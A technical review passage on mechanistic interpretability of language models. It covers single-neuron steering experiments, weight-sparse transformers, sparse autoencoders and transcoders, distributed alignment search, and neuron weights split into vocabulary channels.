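In Qwen3-4B, steering neuron 347 in layer 25 made the model answer all 12 English prompts tested in Chinese. The switch came at an alignment of 0.32, which requires an added vector about a third as long as the stream. The text became incoherent at an alignment of about 0.84, which requires a vector about one and a half times as long as the stream. The model switched to Chinese even when the prompt told it to answer only in English.

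Arithmetic gave a similar result. When Liu steered neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the model began to answer sums such as "a + b =" with the product of the two numbers, even when the prompt included worked examples of addition. The effect started at an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4, and the limit was again about 0.84. Steering a neuron in Qwen3.5-2B had the same effect from an alignment of 0.31.

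Random neurons from the same layers never produced either switch at matched strengths, and the model kept writing fluent English or adding correctly. But Liu tested only ten random neurons in the language neuron's layer, so up to about 28 percent of the neurons there could have the same effect.

When the steering stopped, the model mostly went back to adding, but it usually kept writing in Chinese. The text it had already written seems to explain the difference. When Liu started the answer in Chinese without steering, the model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

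Ordinary gradients did little to identify these neurons. The Llama arithmetic neuron ranked last by gradient in a pool of 61 neurons, and the language neuron was in the bottom few percent of its ranking. Adding a small amount of the arithmetic neuron's write vector hardly affects the next token, but adding a large amount changes the answer over about eight tokens. Liu criticizes only simple gradients and did not test integrated gradients.

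These experiments show that adding a write vector can switch the output, but not that the neuron normally does so. Before steering, the residual stream's alignment with the write vector is usually close to zero. The added vector is a third as long as the whole stream, which may be far larger than anything the neuron produces on real text. Ablating the neuron on Chinese text could test whether Qwen3-4B normally uses it to choose Chinese.

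The rule that steering works if the output switches before it becomes incoherent is true almost by definition, as Liu acknowledges. Liu's more useful finding is that the output collapses at a fairly predictable point. When Liu steered random neurons in eight models, the output of seven broke down, on average, once the added vector was 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as the stream. In Gemma-3-4B, it broke down at only 0.31 times. Language and arithmetic neurons in other models start to switch the output at about that level, so similar neurons in Gemma might have no usable range. Liu has no comparable way to predict where a switch will start, and expects no switch in behaviours that lack distinct alternatives.

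### Why GPT-2 XL gave a different result

The studies used the word "neuron" in the same way but ran very different tests.

| Neurons | How researchers chose them | What they changed | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-4's descriptions, or activations | Swapped in the value from another prompt | The other prompt's answer |
| Capital neuron | Attribution score | Multiplied the activation by 0 to 2 | The state instead of its capital |
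| Language and arithmetic neurons | Activation differences, then steering | Added a vector a third to one and a half times as long as the stream | Chinese instead of English, or a product instead of a sum |
| Sudoku neurons | Activation when one digit is possible | Set the activation to its average | A much lower logit for that placement |

Different definitions of success probably explain most of the disagreement. In the GPT-2 XL audit, a neuron's value from the prompt about France had to make the model give "Paris" as the capital of Canada. A neuron like L23/N8079 would fail this test because both prompts ask for a capital, so its value would be about the same in each and swapping it would change almost nothing.

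Changing a single neuron could also fail to change the answer in a model with one dedicated neuron per country. Giving the Canada neuron its value from the France prompt switches it off, removing evidence for Canada without adding any for France. Giving the France neuron its value from that prompt adds evidence for France but leaves the Canada neuron on. Unless one signal is much stronger than the other, the answer changes reliably only if both values change.

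A single neuron can add more or less of one fixed vector. That may be enough to switch between two languages or two arithmetic operations, or to favour one cell over the rest, but selecting one answer from hundreds usually takes several neurons.

The strength of the intervention also affects whether the output changes. The audit used only values that occur on real prompts, while the language and arithmetic neurons switched the output only after very large additions. But strength can't explain the results for the capital neuron, which needed no more than twice its normal activation, or for the Sudoku neurons, which were set only to their averages.

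Selecting neurons by GPT-4's unreliable descriptions may also have missed useful ones. When Arora and colleagues traced addition in Llama, the neuron whose attribution scores best identified sums ending in 1 had a description about the word "and" before lists, so someone looking for arithmetic neurons by description would have missed it.

Architecture may also contribute. GPT-2 XL has ungated neurons, whereas Llama and Qwen have gated ones, and Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model represent more features while keeping its activations sparse. Gating can't be essential, though, because the Sudoku model uses the same activation function as GPT-2. Running RelP on GPT-2 XL with the audit's tasks would show how much of the difference comes from the model rather than the method.

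### Training models to use fewer connections

All these neurons come from models trained without any pressure to be interpretable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) added such pressure in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many neurons uses up scarce connections.

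Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when everything else stayed at its average activation. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Ablating just the units in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. (The TinyStories model that Korznikov and colleagues built, which limits active neurons rather than weights, also has small circuits, of about 12 neurons.)

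In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit uses two MLP neurons and one attention head. A detector neuron is positive on both kinds of opening mark, while a type neuron is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. At the end of the string, the head uses the detector's signal to find the opening mark and copies the type neuron's signal from there. Both neurons are necessary, but only the type neuron's signal indicates which kind of mark to use.

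The two neurons and the parts of the head involved have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses nine of them. The others may serve different purposes. Some of the circuit's units responded to exactly one thing across the full training data, but others did not.

In another circuit, the model decides whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens. A long list dilutes this average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This circuit runs through attention heads, not MLP neurons.

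In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights in MLP layers by removing one at a time and recording where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". These rules describe a weight's effect on the output, whereas most neuron descriptions describe when a neuron is active.

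To check a rule, they removed the weight on every token except those where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75 percent of the damage and the opposite rule undid no more than 25 percent. It also had to apply to at most half of all tokens, so that a rule covering every token could not pass.

On new text, 15 percent of the nonzero weights sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably passed, compared with 0.4 percent in Pythia 70M. Those two models also differ in training data, so it is more informative to compare two models with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. In that comparison, 9.6 percent of the weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the ordinary one. Even in the sparse models, most of the nonzero weights sampled had no short rule that held up on new text.

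Weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely to ever match the most capable ones, so they have started to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary models, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. The results so far are preliminary.

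## Learned directions in place of neurons

Weight-sparse training changes a model so that its neurons are easier to understand. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and looks for better units inside it. If a concept activates 20 neurons at once, the unit to test may be the whole pattern across them. This pattern is a direction in activation space, a list v with one weight per neuron, scaled to length 1. If h is the list of the layer's activations, v · h measures how much of the pattern is present, and changing that amount changes all 20 activations together. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

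There are infinitely many directions to choose from. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn thousands of them from activations, without labels. Distributed alignment search starts from a named concept and learns the directions that best change the output when patched. Evidence is mixed on whether either approach gives better control over behaviour than neurons do.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

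A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic helped to bring the method to language models in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), which found units for concepts such as DNA sequences and legal language in a small transformer. The standard version computes

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Σ z_j d_j + c

where z_j is the activation of unit j, d_j is its direction, and b and c are constant vectors. The dictionary often has 16 to 64 times as many units as x has coordinates. Training minimises

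average of |x − x̂|² + λ Σ z_j

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second keeps most units at zero. Some later versions drop the second term and keep only the K largest activations at each token.

A transcoder uses nearly the same equations but has a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer, x, and predicts the layer's output, y:

ŷ = Σ z_j d_j + c, with z = TopK(Ex + b)

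TopK sets all but the K largest values to zero. A transcoder is therefore a wide MLP layer in which few neurons are active, and each neuron has read weights and a write vector.

Both methods are meant to find the features a model uses, but in an ordinary model nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues could check the methods in the Sparse Transformer, which they had built with interpretable neurons. They trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on its middle MLP layer. Each had the same number of units as the layer has neurons, and the same number active at a time. For every neuron, they found the learned direction closest to its true write vector, then averaged the cosine similarities.

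The average was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. Random directions would have scored about 0.24, because one of 8,192 random vectors in 256 dimensions usually lies fairly close to any target.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder did worse because it has the seemingly easier task of reproducing its own input. It can copy the layer's output using convenient directions that don't match the layer's own, whereas the transcoder also has to predict from the layer's input when each direction should appear.

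The transcoder had an advantage because it has almost the same form as the layer it was imitating. But it kept its lead when the researchers changed the number of active units or the rule for choosing them. With four active units instead of eight, for example, the scores were 0.661 and 0.378. The test compares only directions, so it doesn't show how ablating a learned unit affects the model's predictions.

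### Good detectors with random directions

A learned unit can track a concept without driving it, for the same reason a neuron can. The encoder weights in E determine when the unit fires, but its effect on the output also depends on d_j. This fits the result for the ten name units in GPT-2, where the more selective units did not have larger effects.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, separated detection from control experimentally. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B with every direction d_j fixed at a random value, so that training could adjust little besides the encoder. They compared these autoencoders with normally trained ones.

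One test used the single best unit to predict a label, such as the sentiment or language of a text. With about 225 units active at each token, the trained autoencoders and those with random directions were both 70 percent accurate. Another test changed one fact about a city by swapping in unit values from a different city. A successful edit might make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages how often the chosen fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The trained autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74 and those with random directions scored 0.57 to 0.62, so the random directions gave much less control even though they predicted labels equally well.

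Korznikov and colleagues put more weight on another baseline, in which each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Autoencoders trained this way matched normal ones on editing, and a language model could describe their units almost as well (0.88 compared with 0.90). The researchers conclude that passing the usual tests doesn't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

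However, this baseline is less random than it sounds, because it leaves plenty of room for learning. A vector that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), which is higher than the autoencoder's average in the recovery test.

Their experiment on artificial data gives a stronger reason for doubt. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder all explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, which keeps exactly the K largest activations, recovered 43 percent. The artificial features were independent, unlike those in real text. But if autoencoders for language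 models have the same weakness, many will have no unit for a rare concept, and ablating the closest available unit would be a poor test of whether the model uses it.

### Separating concepts and removing them

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared autoencoder units with the "neurons" of the underlying model. By "neurons" they mean coordinates of a layer's hidden vector, not MLP neurons. They measured how differently each unit responds to k concepts. Let f_i be the distribution of its activations on concept i, M the average of these distributions, and H the entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The unit's separability is

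S = √((H(M) − average H(f_i)) / log₂ k)

S is 0 if the unit responds in the same way to every concept and 1 if its activations on different concepts never overlap. On news articles in four categories, S averaged 0.37 for the coordinates of Gemma-2-2B, 0.65 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 units, and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. Both autoencoders also scored higher than the coordinates on the other four datasets.

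Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A unit that is active on only one concept gets a score of 1, even if it fires on just one article, and autoencoders have many units that rarely fire. But greater sparsity doesn't always help. In an earlier version of the paper, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of active units from 116 to 55, and separability on a set of film reviews fell by 18 percent.

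Separability is a correlational measure, so Fereidouni and colleagues also tried to remove one concept at a time. They measured the drop in the model's accuracy on that concept minus its average drop on the others. The results depended on the type of intervention. When they zeroed the units most active on the concept, the autoencoders did better than the base model's coordinates in only 19 of 40 comparisons.

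With a gentler method, the autoencoders did better in 38 of 40 cases. This method multiplies each activation by 1 − p, where p is the estimated probability that an activation of that size came from the target concept, and it leaves unusual values alone. On the news articles, the difference was 60 percentage points for the larger autoencoder and 35 for the coordinates. The intervention also did less damage to the model's general predictions.

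Across the layers and autoencoders tested, removal was more precise where separability was higher, with a correlation of 0.77 for the partial methods. But each data point is a whole set of units, and the data mix autoencoders with base models. The correlation therefore can't show that the most separable unit in a layer has the largest effect, which would have to be tested by removing units one at a time.

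### Learning a direction by patching it

Distributed alignment search, introduced by Atticus Geiger and colleagues in 2023, selects directions by their effect on the output. Suppose a model is processing prompt B, and h_A and h_B are the activations of one layer on prompts A and B. Patching from A along a direction v gives

h_patched = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

The amount of v now matches prompt A, while everything at right angles to v still comes from B. Training adjusts v so that the patched model answers as it should if only the chosen concept had changed. The method can also learn several directions at right angles to one another that span a subspace.

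*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares such subspaces with other units. The paper uses "neuron" for any coordinate of any hidden vector, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity. Those compared here come from the residual stream and attention heads, so none are MLP neurons.

For each concept, the researchers trained a mask to select the coordinates, or the units of a published autoencoder, that, when patched, best changed the answer as intended. The table shows how often the patched Llama 3.1 8B gave the expected answer, as a percentage averaged over layers.

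| Concept | Learned subspace | Selected coordinates | Selected autoencoder units | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Language of a city | 63 | 58 | 55 | 47 |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Carried digit in an addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

In half of the tests on cities, the prompt asks about something other than the patched concept, so the answer should stay the same. Patching nothing would score about 50 percent, and no method scored much higher on countries. Mueller and colleagues also found only weak evidence that the model represents a carried digit.

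The learned subspaces could be expected to lead. Every set of coordinates defines a subspace, so distributed alignment search has many more options than a mask, and it trains on the same measure that the benchmark uses for scoring. The result that autoencoder units did worse than plain coordinates is more surprising, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. The averages include layers where the concept may be absent, but the order was the same in the best layer for answer position, where learned subspaces scored 91 percent, coordinates 73 and autoencoder units 65. Patching the whole vector in its best layer scored 68 percent, slightly more than the autoencoder units.

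The autoencoders were trained on general text rather than on these tasks, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Still, the benchmark results give no reason to prefer their units for controlling a known concept. The closest comparison for MLP neurons is the agreement experiment in Llama 3.1 8B, where neuron circuits were about as small as autoencoder circuits.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on two later entries that improved on the learned subspaces by extending distributed alignment search with nonlinear functions. Both raised Llama's average score from 58 to 70 percent on countries and from 75 to 83 or 84 percent on continents. Only the simpler method was tested on the carried digit, and it did not improve the score there.

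However, a flexible enough function could compute the concept on its own instead of finding it in the model, just as a powerful probe can. Arad and colleagues therefore call for more controls before anyone treats these results as evidence about the model's own variables.

### Directions that create their own effect

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that even a single direction can be misleading, because patching along it can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

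Their construction needs only two perpendicular directions. One, d, tracks the concept but has no effect on the output. In an MLP layer, d could be a pattern in which two neurons fire together and their write vectors cancel. The other, s, would affect the output if it changed, but it has the same value whether or not the concept is present. Patching either direction alone doesn't change the output, because the output doesn't depend on d and the value of s is the same in both prompts.

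But suppose we patch along their combination, v = (d + s)/√2. If the concept is present in prompt A and absent from prompt B, the values might be:

| Activation | Amount of d | Amount of s |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt B | −1 | 0 |
| Prompt B after patching from A along v | 0 | 1 |

The amount of v is 1/√2 in A and −1/√2 in B, so patching from A into B adds √2 × v, which is d + s. The difference in d between the prompts therefore changes s, which affects the output. The patch appears to have moved the concept from A to B, although s is 0 on both prompts in the unmodified model.

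MLP layers have many directions that could track a concept without driving it. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small, on the task of naming the person who receives something. The model has to keep track of which name came first. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for name order among the MLP neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. They measured the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of more than 100 percent means the patch reversed the preference on average.

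| Patch | Reduction in the preference |
|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% |
| All neurons in the layer | −8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer, when it should have transferred all the layer's information about the order of the names. Removing the disconnected part of the learned direction also eliminated most of the direction's effect, which shouldn't happen if the rest carried the signal. The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in a similar check. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching in the residual stream is less prone to the problem, so the benchmark's subspaces are probably less exposed to it.

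The same arithmetic allows another interpretation, in which we describe the layer by v and u = (d − s)/√2 instead of d and s. Both v and u track the concept, but they push the output in opposite directions, so their effects normally cancel. In this interpretation, v is a real signal, and patching it alone reveals the effect that u usually cancels. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the coordinates of their toy network turns the illusory direction into the genuine one. But they find it implausible that language models contain such cancelling pairs in every MLP layer where their argument predicts an illusion.

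In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including developers of distributed alignment search, argued that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

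The dispute is mainly about what to call the direction. Under either name, patching v shows that the model would respond to a change in v alone, but not that the concept affects the output through this layer when all the layer's activations change together. Single neurons can have the same problem. If two neurons track a concept equally and have opposite write vectors, patching one changes the output, but patching both has no effect. A method that searches all directions for the largest effect is more likely to find such a case.

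### Splitting one neuron into channels

Directions can also divide a neuron into smaller parts. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* finds these parts from the weights alone. The method passes a weight vector w through the output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If w mixes many concepts, the scores tend to form a bell curve. If it represents one concept, a few related tokens tend to have extreme scores, which raises the curve's kurtosis, a measure of how heavy its tails are.

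The method searches for a vector v, called a vocabulary channel, that maximises

λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + cosine similarity of v and w

The second term keeps the channel close to the neuron's own weights. After finding a channel, the method masks the tokens that stand out in it and searches again, 50 times in all. Removing a channel of length 1 from the neuron gives

w_ablated = w − (w · v)v

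The researchers tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To test what the neurons read, they took the 1,000 inputs that activated each neuron most and matched each input x to the channel v with the highest v · x. Removing a channel from the gate weights w reduced the neuron's activation almost to zero on that channel's inputs and left it nearly unchanged on the rest. Some of this follows from the matching, since removing v lowers w · x by (w · v)(v · x). But the matching alone doesn't guarantee that one channel would account for nearly all of the activation.

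On the writing side, where all the channels act together, the researchers tested each channel by inserting the write vector into a prompt that leads the model to put the vector into words. Removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 percent less frequent in the answers, while removing a different channel from the same neuron made those tokens 14 to 24 percent more frequent on average.

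These tests show that a neuron's weights contain parts that can be removed separately. They measure the neuron's activation and the words the model produces from the neuron's write vector, so they don't show how much the model relies on any channel when it predicts ordinary text.

The same method could make that experiment more precise. For a neuron that fires on both French and chemical formulas, a researcher could remove only the French channel from the write vector and measure the loss on French chemistry texts. If the model then predicted the French words worse but the formulas as well as before, damage to the chemistry feature could not explain the result.
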